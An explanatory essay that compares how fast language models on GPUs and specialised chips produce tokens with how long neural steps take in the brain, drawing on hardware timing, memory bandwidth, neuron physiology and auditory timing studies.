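Today's digital machines need hundreds of thousands of clock cycles to simulate 10 milliseconds of brain activity, mostly because moving data takes so long. Data movement also slows the chips that run current AI systems. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, argues from this in a short post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). No useful computation on such a chip finishes in anything close to a nanosecond, the length of a clock cycle, so Erdil thinks it is misleading to divide a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate and treat the result as a difference in thinking speed.

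### From a clock cycle to a word

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large tables of stored numbers, called weights. These matrix multiplications consist of many small multiplications and additions that can run in parallel, so AI companies use graphics processors (GPUs), which have very large numbers of arithmetic units.

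Erdil works through the timing on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU. Its arithmetic units must wait for numbers to arrive from a cache, a small store on the chip. Reading the nearest cache takes about 30 clock cycles, and reading the next one takes 200 to 350. Setting up each piece of work adds more delay, so even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds. A multiplication that keeps most of the arithmetic units busy takes at least about 100 microseconds.

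He then counts the multiplications that must happen one after another. A typical large model has about 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two multiplications in series. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 50 tokens a second.

| Operation on an A100 at 1.41 GHz | Clock cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One tick of the clock | 1 | 0.7 nanoseconds |
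| Reading the nearest cache | about 30 | 21 nanoseconds |
| Reading the next cache | 200 to 350 | 140 to 250 nanoseconds |
| Smallest matrix multiplication | about 6,300 | 4.5 microseconds |
| Efficient matrix multiplication | about 141,000 | 100 microseconds |
| One token, 200 efficient multiplications in series | about 28 million | 20 milliseconds |

This was a reasonable estimate for early 2024, but it describes a GPU run economically. At 4.5 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. The matrices in a large model are too big for one chip to multiply that quickly, but a company can split them across several chips. In a later paper, *Inference economics of language models* (2025), Erdil cites 2024 measurements of about 150 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on Nvidia GPUs.

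Erdil concluded in 2024 that current models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, but his timing figures alone do not support that. In 20 milliseconds, a brain completes about two neural steps of 10 milliseconds each, while the model completes 100 layers. The model would be 50 times faster if one layer contributed as much to a thought as one neural step, but nobody knows whether it does.

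The conclusion rests more on throughput. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. At the time, a leading model needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations to produce one token, so a machine with the brain's capacity could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. This is a fair reply to the claim that a GPU has more computing power than a brain, but spare capacity does not speed up a series of steps that each depend on the one before.

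A better defence, raised in the discussion under the post, is that a model can write faster if it is allowed to write worse. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5 but did better on hard problems. If speed on any task counted as thinking speed, a pocket calculator would think faster than GPT-4. Another commenter proposed comparing times only on tasks that both a person and a model can do, and judged that language models were 10 to 100 times faster on those. This measure seems more useful, and it gives a ratio far below ten million.

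### Why clocks stopped getting faster

Clock rates rose for decades because smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip hotter. The power a chip uses is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance of the parts that switch (how much charge they need per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. With each generation of chips, transistors became about 0.7 times as wide. Capacitance and voltage fell by the same factor, and the clock rate could rise to about 1.4 times its previous value, so each transistor used about half as much power. Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, so the heat per square centimetre stayed about the same.

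Until the mid-2000s, manufacturers could shrink transistors and raise clock rates without producing more heat per square centimetre, because they also lowered the voltage. At still lower voltages, transistors leaked too much current when switched off, so the voltage stayed near 1 volt. Another step of shrinking transistors and raising clock rates would then have doubled the heat per square centimetre. Manufacturers instead held clock rates roughly steady and used the extra transistors for parallel work.

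A newer chip therefore does far more work per second, but a chain of dependent operations runs only a little faster on it. Erdil (2025) models mathematically how fast a group of GPUs can generate text if cost is ignored. The predicted speeds for Llama 3 70B are 105 tokens a second on the V100, 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the H100.

### Waiting for memory

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the rate at which they could read from memory rose only 17-fold. A large model's weights do not fit in the processor's caches, so they are stored in separate memory chips beside it. *A3C3* (2026) describes how the weights have to move from those chips to the arithmetic units for each token. Reading all 80 gigabytes of an H100's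 memory takes about 24 milliseconds, so a model that filled that memory could generate at most 41 tokens a second, even with infinitely fast arithmetic.

Most of the arithmetic units would be idle during those 24 milliseconds. Reading a two-byte weight from an H100's memory takes about 0.6 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) at full speed. Using that weight for one customer takes two operations, or 0.002 picoseconds when all the arithmetic units are busy. The chip could do the same arithmetic for about 300 customers in the time it takes to read the weights once.

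When a batch is small, loading a model's weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so companies that sell access to a model collect requests from many customers and run them together. *Minions* (2025) puts the point where arithmetic starts to take longer at a batch of more than 100 for most models and hardware. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports timings on an A100 GPU for the last layer of a model that chooses among 262,144 possible tokens. One request took 203 microseconds, and 64 requests together took about 250, so the extra 63 added only about 47 microseconds. But 4,096 requests took about 5.6 milliseconds, and every request in that batch had to wait the full time.

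Adding chips reduces the reading time, because each chip holds and reads only part of the weights. The chips then have to combine their partial results several times per layer, and none of them can go on until the messages arrive. In the simplest version of Erdil's model,

time per token = 2 × L × r × h × (√N − 1) + M ÷ (N × B)

where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer, h the time for one message to pass between neighbouring chips, N the number of chips, M the size of the weights and B the speed at which one chip reads its memory. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights at two bytes each. The table uses Erdil's four exchanges per layer, one microsecond per message and the H100's 3.3 terabytes a second.

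| H100s | Reading weights | Waiting for messages | Total | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 11.2 ms | about 90 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | about 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | about 160 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 ms | 19.6 ms | 19.6 ms | about 50 |

The model gets slower with more than 26 chips, though a large group of chips could run it faster than the table shows if they were wired together differently. With the best number of chips, the time per token grows with the two-thirds power of the message delay and the one-third power of the reading time. Cutting the message delay to an eighth would therefore make the model write about four times faster, while making memory eight times faster would only double its speed.

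Ma and Patterson also rank low delay between chips above high capacity, because writing text involves frequent small messages. One of their proposals is to stack memory on top of the processor. Stacked chips are hard to cool, so they suggest running the arithmetic units at a low clock speed, which would do little harm because writing a token requires so little arithmetic for each number fetched from memory. Such a chip is intended to write text faster despite its slower clock.

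### How far light travels in a tick

A commenter on Erdil's post who works on AI chips suggested avoiding the memory problem by giving every weight its own arithmetic unit, so that the weights never have to move. By his count an H100 has about 560,000 such units, so a model with 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3, would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. He thought this machine could run about a million times faster than a brain working at 1 kHz, but after allowing about ten clock ticks per layer, he found that this would need a clock of 6 to 10 GHz. At the H100's 1.755 GHz, ten ticks take 5.7 nanoseconds, which is about 175,000 times shorter than a one-millisecond neural step.

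Someone replied that the speed of light would rule this out for a larger machine. With 10¹⁵ arithmetic units, the silicon would cover about two square kilometres. Light needs more than 3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick at no more than about 300 kHz. That is 300 times the brain's 1 kHz. If signals had to cross more than once per tick, the limit would be lower.

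The chip engineer answered that nobody would run such a machine on one clock. Modern chips have separate regions with their own clocks, and groups of chips could each handle one layer, with optical links between them. His opponent replied that messages would still take time to cross the machine, so the wait for each token would be about the same.

Both are partly right, because dividing the machine shortens the distances but does not remove them. If 100 layers share the two square kilometres equally, each is a tenth as wide as the whole machine, so the limit rises tenfold, to about 3 MHz, or 3,000 times the brain's 1 kHz. For the GPT-3-sized machine, one layer would cover about 3 square metres, which light crosses in 6 nanoseconds. The layer's ten ticks take about as long, so this delay would roughly halve the speed-up. The speed of light is therefore a minor obstacle for a machine the size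 of GPT-3, but a serious one for a machine with as many parts as a brain has synapses, unless engineers can stack the silicon in three dimensions and keep it cool.

### How much the brain does per step

In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay that uses hardware figures from 2021, Jake Cannell accepts that the brain is about a million times slower than a computer, in both firing rate and signal speed. He argues that the brain is slow because running faster takes more energy. By his estimate, a machine with one physical part for every synapse would use about 10 watts at 1 kHz, as a brain does. It would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. At 10 megawatts, a machine the size of a brain would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

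On a fixed power budget, a designer has to choose between a large memory that works slowly and a small one that works fast. Cannell thinks a learning machine gets more from the large memory, if only because it has to store its experiences. A 2021 GPU had enough arithmetic capacity to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 GPUs together could hold the network, and he expects them to run about 1,000 copies of it in parallel.

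A GPU's fast clock has to make up for having far fewer parts that work at once. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses that can all work at the same time, while an H100 has 560,000 arithmetic units. The GPU would have to use each unit about 180 million times to do what all the synapses do once, which takes about a tenth of a second. That is slower than the brain, although a program that skipped idle synapses would be much faster, because most synapses are idle at any moment.

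Cannell also argues that the brain needs close to the minimum number of steps. People recognise complicated images in 100 milliseconds to a second, which allows for a dozen to a hundred steps of about 10 milliseconds each (later sections examine the evidence). If the brain is already near that minimum, a cleverer design could not gain much speed by using fewer steps. He concludes that a superintelligence would have little speed advantage over an artificial brain if both ran on similar ordinary chips at the same clock rate.

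His conclusion compares two machines with each other, and both might still be much faster than a living brain. By his figures, a large speed-up is possible. A brain-like machine running a thousand times faster than a brain would use 10 kilowatts, about as much as fourteen H100s, and he says it would produce about as much heat per unit of surface as current GPUs. The brain evolved to use only as much power as a body could supply, but a company can buy 10 kilowatts. The main obstacle is that nobody has built such hardware at close to the necessary size. The BrainScaleS chips, which run a thousand times faster than biological neurons, have 512 neurons each.

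The claim about the minimum number of steps also covers fewer kinds of thinking than the conclusion does. Cannell's evidence comes mainly from vision, and he argues that this is enough because the cortex learns every task in much the same way. But he concedes that brains are probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers, and he leaves out the learned methods by which people discover theories or write programs. Those methods are long chains of steps, where a machine's shorter steps would save the most time.

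### Shorter steps and what they cost

Cerebras and Groq already avoid the trip to separate memory chips by designing processors that keep a model's weights in fast memory on the chip itself. Cerebras makes each processor out of a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Gwern Branwen (2025), in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, discusses a Cerebras demonstration in which a 70-billion-weight Llama model wrote 1,500 tokens a second, 30 times the limit Erdil had calculated about a year earlier.

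The drawback is that on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon. An H100 has about 50 megabytes of it in its main cache, so holding the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model there would take 2,800 GPUs. Erdil's 2025 paper assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that price, the 2,800 GPUs would cost $5,600 an hour, while the two GPUs that could hold the model in ordinary GPU memory would cost $4. Chips designed to keep models in on-chip memory have much more of it, but Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew it and that both companies had to add external memory.

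Smaller batches need no new hardware. In Erdil's model, the best balance of price and speed for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, is 61 tokens a second at $1.31 per million tokens, with 58 requests in each batch. The fastest possible setup produces 122 tokens a second, using 48 GPUs for a single request. At $2 an hour per GPU, that costs about $220 per million tokens. This is nearly 170 times as much for twice the speed, so a provider has little reason to offer it. Both figures already include speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once.

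A machine with an arithmetic unit for every weight of a GPT-3-sized model has been proposed but not built. It would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s, which would rent for about $620,000 an hour at $2 per H100, though simple arithmetic circuits should be cheaper than complete GPUs. The engineer who proposed it did not expect anyone to build it soon, because companies can earn more from the same silicon and power with slower systems that share hardware among customers.

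Branwen suggests building one finished model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits, cooling the chip enough to raise its clock rate, and training models in which a single wide layer does the work of several. The last change would reduce the number of steps as well as their length. He would not be surprised if, with all the improvements he lists, a short programming task that took 1,500 milliseconds could take about 10. He gives no prices, and he doubts that anyone would need programs that quickly.

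### Faster steps and worse methods

One commenter on Erdil's post argued that a machine does not need to match the brain's efficiency, because its steps are shorter and it has time to take more of them. How many more depends on what counts as a step. A neural step of 10 milliseconds lasts as long as about ten million clock cycles, but only 100 efficient matrix multiplications on an A100, or about 2,000 of the smallest possible ones.

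The allowance also helps little if the worse method needs more and more steps as the problem gets harder. Participants discussed chess, where early programs searched huge numbers of moves and people looked closely at a few. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but programs on ordinary computers were well behind him. One participant thought those programs would have matched the best players if given far more time than their opponents. Another replied that extra time helped humans more, because they wasted less of it on bad moves.

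A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. A program that tries all of them must do 35 × 35, or 1,225, times as much work to look ahead by one more move for each player, so a machine a thousand times faster can search only about one move further in the same time. Programs on ordinary computers eventually overtook the best humans through both faster chips and much better ways of deciding which moves to ignore.

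## How long one neural step takes

The speed-ups calculated so far mostly assume that a neural step takes either 1 or 10 milliseconds, and the choice changes the answer tenfold. Both figures can be right because a step has several parts, some much longer than others. A step begins when a spike reaches a synapse and ends when the receiving cell fires. Most cells spend nearly all of that time waiting for enough input.

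### From one spike to the next

A spike that reaches a synapse opens channels that let calcium into the end of the axon. The calcium makes small packets release transmitter, the chemical that carries the signal, into the gap. Sabatini and Regehr (1996), in *Timing of neurotransmission at fast synapses in the mammalian brain*, measured the delay in the rat cerebellum by recording the voltage and calcium current in the axon's endings optically and the receiving cell's response electrically. At body temperature, the receiving cell began to respond 150 microseconds after the incoming spike began, before that spike was over. The packets released their transmitter 60 microseconds after the calcium entered. The 150-microsecond delay is far shorter than the millisecond von Neumann assumed in 1945. At room temperature, the calcium that triggered release entered later in the spike, so measurements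 on cooled tissue probably overstate the delay.

Some transmitter is also released late. *Delayed Release of Neurotransmitter from Cerebellar Granule Cells* (Atluri and Regehr, 1998) describes a rapid release within a few milliseconds of the spike, followed by a slower, more sustained one.

How quickly the current in the receiving cell rises and fades depends on which receptors the transmitter binds to. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, simulated a rat cortical cell with typical values. The current through AMPA receptors, the fast excitatory kind, rises with a time constant of 0.3 milliseconds and fades with one of 3 milliseconds. (A time constant is the time a quantity takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value, or to complete about 63 per cent of a rise.) The rise and fade constants are 2 and 8 milliseconds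 for GABA-A receptors, which inhibit the cell, and 2 and 70 milliseconds for NMDA receptors, which are excitatory but slow. These are model settings, and real receptors match them only roughly.

The current charges the cell's membrane, and the charge then leaks away over the membrane time constant. Revah, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding performance of cortical neurons critically depends on their morphological and neurophysiological properties*, measured average time constants of 31.3 milliseconds in layer 4 of the mouse cortex and 17.3 milliseconds in layer 5. They used brain slices at about 30 °C, a few degrees below body temperature. In an active brain, many open synapses also make the membrane leakier, so the time constants there are probably shorter.

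The leak makes timing matter. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, an input that arrived 20 milliseconds ago has 37 per cent of its effect left, and one that arrived 60 milliseconds ago has 5 per cent. If a cell receives a steady input that would eventually hold its voltage at V∞, the time it takes to reach the threshold Vθ from a starting voltage V₀ is

t = τ × ln((V∞ − V₀) ÷ (V∞ − Vθ))

where τ is the membrane time constant. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest and the input would settle at 30 millivolts above rest. A cell starting from rest fires after 22 milliseconds. A cell that is already 10 millivolts above rest fires after 14 milliseconds, and a cell within 1 millivolt of the threshold fires after about 2. Doubling the input brings the time from rest down to 8 milliseconds. The length of a neural step thus depends on how strong the input is and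 on what the cell was doing beforehand.

The spike then travels along the axon. Thin axons in the cortex carry spikes at less than a metre a second, so each millimetre adds more than a millisecond. The refractory period, which lasts a few milliseconds according to Maass's *On the relevance of time in neural computation and learning* (2001), delays only the cell's next spike.

| Part of the process | Time | Where the figure comes from |
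|---|---|---|
| Release of transmitter after calcium enters | 0.06 ms | Sabatini and Regehr, rat cerebellum |
| Start of the response after the incoming spike begins | 0.15 ms | the same |
| Rise of AMPA current | 0.3 ms | Beniaguev and colleagues, model setting |
| Spike | 1 to 2 ms | Gerstner and colleagues, typical value |
| Fading of AMPA current | 3 ms | model setting |
| Refractory period | a few ms, then a few more of reduced response | Maass, typical value |
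| Fading of GABA-A current | 8 ms | model setting |
| Membrane time constant | 17 to 31 ms | Revah and colleagues, mouse cortex |
| Fading of NMDA current | 70 ms | model setting |
| Effects of neuromodulators | tenths of a second to minutes | varies with the receptor |

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and acetylcholine, are chemicals that change how cells respond to other inputs. Many of them act slowly because their receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly.

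### Firing rates and the figure of 200 Hz

Bostrom and McCulloch both gave about 200 Hz as a neuron's peak firing rate, or one spike every 5 milliseconds. The refractory period makes this a sensible ceiling for an ordinary cell. If a neuron can't fire for about 3 milliseconds after each spike and responds weakly for the next few, a steady rate much above 200 Hz is hard to reach.

Some cells can fire several hundred times a second, including fast-spiking inhibitory cells in the cortex and cells in the brainstem that track the timing of sounds. The potassium channels in these cells open and close unusually quickly, which ends each spike sooner and shortens the recovery.

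Most cortical cells fire far less often. Revah and colleagues put the rate of individual cells in the mouse cortex at no more than a few spikes a second. Nearly half of their layer 5 cells fired in bursts, short runs of closely spaced spikes. A cell that fires a burst and then goes quiet has a high peak rate but a low average.

The immediate cause of the low rates is that excitation and inhibition largely cancel. A cortical cell gets hundreds to thousands of inputs a second, but its average voltage stays below the threshold, and it fires only when chance fluctuations carry it over. The usual explanation for why brains work this way is energy. Each spike lets sodium into the cell and sets off currents at thousands of synapses, and cells must use energy to pump the ions back. If half of the brain's 20 watts goes to spikes and their effects at an average of 2 Hz, an average of 200 Hz would need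 about a kilowatt.

An ordinary cell can fire at about 200 Hz when driven hard. That figure is a throughput, as is a cell's average firing rate. A neuron firing at 2 Hz leaves half a second between spikes, but it can respond to a sudden strong input within a few milliseconds, so it spends most of that gap without enough input to fire. Maass notes that in vision at least ten synaptic stages finish within 150 milliseconds. That leaves 15 milliseconds or less per stage, enough time for a cell to contribute only one or two spikes.

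Bostrom's estimate of 58 days for a billion neural steps in a row becomes 116 days if each step takes 10 milliseconds and 12 days if each takes 1 millisecond. All of these are much longer than the half second a processor takes, so his point about long serial calculations holds even if his step time is wrong.

### How a group of cells responds faster than its members

According to the threshold formula, a cell at rest takes 22 milliseconds to respond, and a cell within a millivolt of the threshold takes 2 milliseconds. In active cortex, the voltages of thousands of cells fluctuate independently, so at any moment some are just below the threshold. When a new input reaches the whole group, these cells fire almost at once. The rest respond later or not at all, but the group's total firing rate has already gone up.

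Revah and colleagues tested how small a signal a group of neurons could pass on in this way, using layer 4 of the region of mouse cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. Layer 4 gets its outside input from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. A single spike from the thalamus causes a current of roughly 20 picoamperes in a layer 4 cell.

The experimenters injected an artificial current of that size into a cell every 50 milliseconds, on top of a random current that imitated the background activity of the cortex. The random current was different each time, so each injection could represent a separate cell receiving the same signal against its own background. In this way, thirteen real cells represented 25,200 cells. The experimenters then calculated how many of these an ideal observer would have to watch to detect the signal.

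With a slowly fluctuating background like the one measured in layer 4, fewer than 1,000 cells were enough to detect the signal 90 per cent of the time within about 2 milliseconds. This is about a fifteenth of the cells' membrane time constant. A single axon from the thalamus contacts about 700 layer 4 cells, so the number of cells it reaches is close to the number required. Speed matters because inhibition arrives about 2 milliseconds after the signal and shuts the response down.

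Very few cells have to respond for this to work. If 1,000 cells each fire at 5 Hz, about 10 will fire by chance in any 2 milliseconds, give or take about 3. Ten extra spikes, from just 1 per cent of the group, would stand out clearly.

The result depends on two favourable assumptions, that the cells' background inputs are independent and that an ideal observer compares their firing rates. Real neighbouring cells share some background input, and shared fluctuations do not average out, so a real group may have to be larger. A real cell probably compares firing rates less well than the ideal observer. The speed may also vary with the animal's state, because blocking a type of potassium channel that acetylcholine regulates removed the advantage of the slow background.

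Researchers have disagreed about which changes in input a group can pick up this fast. The experiments in *Dynamics of population rate codes in ensembles of neocortical neurons* found that groups transmitted a signal faithfully when it changed how much the input varied. *Ultrafast Population Encoding by Cortical Neurons* (Tchumatchenko, Malyshev and colleagues, 2011) notes that some researchers thought changes in the average input were inherently harder to detect quickly. But a mathematical model in *Representation of Dynamical Stimuli in Populations of Threshold Neurons* predicts that a step in the average input makes part of the group's response jump instantly, provided the background noise does not change too abruptly. Experiments on cells from the visual cortex have since shown nearly instant responses to small steps in the average input, according to *Ultrafast population coding and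 axo-somatic compartmentalization*.

### How much one neuron does in a step

A 10-millisecond step would be slow if a neuron only added up its inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how much more it does. They fed random input spikes to a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large excitatory neuron from the rat cortex. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the simulated cell would fire.

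For comparison, the study first used a simple model neuron that adds up its inputs, leaks and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit could imitate it, but the detailed cell needed a network with seven layers of 128 units each. Given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, this network scored the one with the spike higher 99.1 per cent of the time. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers.

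Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. Without them in the simulation, one hidden layer was enough. An NMDA channel passes much current only if transmitter is present and the membrane around it is already excited, so the effect of one input depends on the activity of its neighbours on the same branch. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so inputs that arrive at different times can interact.

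The experimenters warn against equating one neuron with seven layers, or with about 1,000 artificial neurons, the figure in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). They call their measure an upper bound because a smaller network might do the same job if someone could find it. Michael London told Quanta that a single layer with exponentially more units might eventually suffice. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at University College London, pointed out that the study compares one model with another, and real neurons might be more complex than the simulated one.

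Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated the same simulated cell with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, and in one version about 8,000, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. Their network has one hidden layer and carries between 10 and 20 slowly fading memory values from each millisecond to the next. Memories that faded over about 25 milliseconds, close to a typical membrane time constant, worked best. Much of the earlier network's size therefore came from its lack of memory, which meant it had to recompute everything from the recent input.

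The imitation could also capture complexity that the brain never uses. An abstract on the blog New Savanna (2026) offers some evidence that a cell could use this complexity. Researchers used a training method called TwinProp to adjust the synapses of a simulated layer 5 cell until it could classify images and sounds. The cell also learned to tell whether the number of active inputs among ten was odd or even, which a neuron that simply adds up its inputs cannot do. It is still unknown whether living cells learn anything like this.

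These networks allow a rough check on Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that a thousand transistor operations in a row could do the work of one spike. Adding up 100,000 products in pairs takes 17 rounds, so 20 dependent operations is a generous allowance for each layer. Seven layers then need 140 operations in a row for each millisecond of the cell's activity. If an operation takes four clock cycles at 1 GHz, the chain takes about 0.6 microseconds, about 1,800 times faster than the cell. The smaller network has about three multiplications in a row instead of seven, so it would be about 4,000 times faster. Both figures leave out the time needed to fetch data. They are lower than Yudkowsky and Soares's 10,000, but the hardware is still much faster than the cell.

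The same result reduces the estimated speed lead of language models. The fiftyfold lead based on Erdil's 2024 figures holds only if a layer and a neural step do equal work. If one neural step does the work of seven layers, the lead is about sevenfold. This is also a rough figure, because a language model's layer is much wider than a layer of the imitating network.

### Three step times

Three values for the neural step are defensible, each for a different purpose.

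| Step time | What fits into it | Steps per second | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 ms | a fast synapse acts on a cell already near its threshold | 1,000 | the fastest possible relay, and the timing detail a simulation should keep |
| about 10 ms | a cell gathers inputs, fires and passes the spike on | 100 | counting the stages in a quick chain of cells |
| about 100 ms | a slow NMDA current acts, or a cell's firing rate becomes readable | 10 | processes that need graded values from a few cells |

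The 1-millisecond figure is close to the minimum, and a chain of cells could sustain that pace only if every stage had enough cells near threshold. Cells usually have to collect inputs before firing, and signals take time to travel between them, so 10 milliseconds is a better default. This is consistent with Maass's visual example, which implies 15 milliseconds or less per stage.

Whether a neural step needs 100 milliseconds depends on how many cells carry the signal. A single cell firing irregularly at 50 Hz produces about five spikes in that time, give or take about two, which gives only a rough estimate of its rate. A hundred such cells together produce about five spikes in one millisecond, so they convey the same information a hundred times sooner. Long averaging is necessary only where few cells carry the signal or where the circuit relies on slow receptors.

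A longer step also means more work for the machine. A network that imitates a cell millisecond by millisecond needs 140 dependent operations for a 1-millisecond step, 1,400 for 10 milliseconds and 14,000 for 100, so it remains about 1,800 times faster than the cell. A longer step increases this advantage only if the machine can compute it with fewer operations per millisecond. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000 assumes that it can, because it allows a thousand operations for 10 milliseconds.

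## How finely nervous systems resolve time

Brains can detect time differences much shorter than the 10 milliseconds or so that a neuron usually needs for a step. A person can detect that a sound reached one ear about ten microseconds (millionths of a second) before the other, which is about a hundredth of the length of a spike. Barn owls do about as well, and some electric fish detect differences 25 times smaller.

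### Locating a sound

A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first. The gap between the two arrivals, called the interaural time difference, is zero for a sound straight ahead and largest for a sound directly to one side. In *Microseconds Matter*, Carr and MacLeod (2010) put the useful range at about 600 microseconds for people and 150 for gerbils, whose heads are smaller. They report that people and barn owls can both distinguish sounds about 2° apart.

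Smith and Price (2014), in *Modelling of Human Low Frequency Sound Localization Acuity*, give an even finer human acuity of about 1° for low tones straight ahead. The difference in arrival time between the ears grows by 600 microseconds over 90°, an average of 6.7 microseconds per degree. It changes a little faster than average near the front, so one degree there corresponds to 7 to 9 microseconds, close to the 10 microseconds usually quoted as the human threshold.

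The psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit of ordinary neurons that could measure such small differences. It uses delay lines, axons whose length determines how late a spike arrives, and coincidence detectors, neurons that fire only when spikes from both ears arrive at almost the same time. The axons from the two ears run along a row of these detectors from opposite ends. When a sound comes from straight ahead, the two spikes enter the row at the same time and meet in the middle. When it comes from the right, the right ear's spike enters first and travels further before it meets the left ear's. The position of the most active detector therefore indicates the direction of the sound.

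Suppose the axons carry spikes at 5 metres a second. Moving 25 micrometres along the row, roughly the width of one cell body, lengthens one path and shortens the other by that distance, which changes the relative delay by 10 microseconds. The circuit's precision thus comes from the spacing of its cells, and no cell has to react in 10 microseconds.

Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found such a circuit in the barn owl in 1990, in a part of the brainstem called the nucleus laminaris. *A novel concept for dynamic adjustment of auditory space* notes that several studies of birds and crocodiles support Jeffress's scheme, with each cell tuned narrowly to one direction and its neighbours to adjacent ones.

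### The dispute over mammals

Mammals also have coincidence detectors. *Asymmetric Excitatory Synaptic Dynamics Underlie Interaural Time Difference Processing* describes cells in the brainstem that receive input from both ears and fire when the two inputs arrive at nearly the same time. Researchers disagree about what produces the delays and how the rest of the brain interprets the cells' output.

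According to *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans*, nobody has found Jeffress's row of delay lines in a mammal. The cells on each side of the brain mostly prefer a delay of about an eighth of the sound's cycle. For a 500 Hz tone, whose cycle lasts 2 milliseconds, that is 250 microseconds, more than a gerbil's head can produce. *Extraction of Inter-Aural Time Differences Using a Spiking Neuron Network Model* reports that the cells in gerbils and guinea pigs are broadly tuned and that most respond best to delays at or beyond the edge of the natural range. Cells tuned to delays beyond that range would be useless in Jeffress's scheme.

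Such cells make sense if the brain instead compares how strongly the cells on its two sides are firing. A cell that responds best to an extreme difference has a response curve that is steep across the natural range, so a small movement of the sound changes its firing rate a lot. Suppose a cell's rate falls from 100 spikes a second to none over 250 microseconds of time difference. At the midpoint it fires about 5 spikes in a tenth of a second, give or take 2, and a shift of 10 microseconds changes that by 0.4 of a spike, too little for one cell to signal reliably. A hundred cells together fire about 500 spikes, give or take 22, and the shift changes their total by 40, which is enough to detect.

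Researchers can test the two theories by varying loudness. In Jeffress's scheme, a quieter sound should make every detector fire less without changing which one fires most. Under a code that depends on firing rates, a quieter sound could seem to come from a different direction. People's judgements of direction do depend on loudness, according to *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity*. But the argument for mammals in general relies heavily on small animals. *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency* links the best code to head size as well as to the pitch of the sound, so findings in gerbils may not apply to people.

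Both theories depend on a cell that compares two inputs directly. Its output is an ordinary train of spikes, and a receiving cell can take several milliseconds to respond without losing the microsecond timing information.

### Averaging over many cells

Each cell's timing varies slightly from one occasion to the next, and this variation is called jitter. If n cells respond to the same event, each with a jitter of σ, and their errors are independent, the error of their average is

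σ ÷ √n

A hundred cells with 100 microseconds of jitter each can therefore time an event to 100 ÷ 10, or 10 microseconds. The extra precision takes more cells but not necessarily much more time, because the cells work in parallel.

The cells' errors have to be independent. If a fraction ρ of the variance is common to all the cells, the error of their average becomes σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n), and adding cells soon helps very little.

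| Cells, each with 100 µs of jitter | Error if independent | Error if a tenth of the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 µs | 100 µs |
| 100 | 10 µs | 33 µs |
| 1,000 | 3.2 µs | 32 µs |
| 10,000 | 1 µs | 32 µs |
| 100 million | 0.01 µs | 32 µs |

Luo, Macias and colleagues (2018), in *Neural timing of stimulus events with microsecond precision*, looked for this effect in big brown bats, which find insects by calling and timing the echoes. They played simulated calls to awake bats and recorded from the midbrain. The timing of the most precise single cell's response varied by 140 microseconds from one call to the next, and the typical cell's by more than a millisecond. The timing of the field potential, a voltage produced jointly by many cells near the electrode, varied by as little as 53 microseconds. With the shortest calls, which bats use as they close in on prey, it varied by as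 little as 17 microseconds.

In simulations by the same group, the field potential of 50 cells firing at random within one millisecond had a precision of 75 microseconds. This was about four times better than one cell, while the formula allows a factor of seven. The group forecasts a precision of 3.2 microseconds for 1,000 cells with 100 microseconds of jitter each. If the shortfall were the same as in the simulation, the figure would be nearer 6 microseconds.

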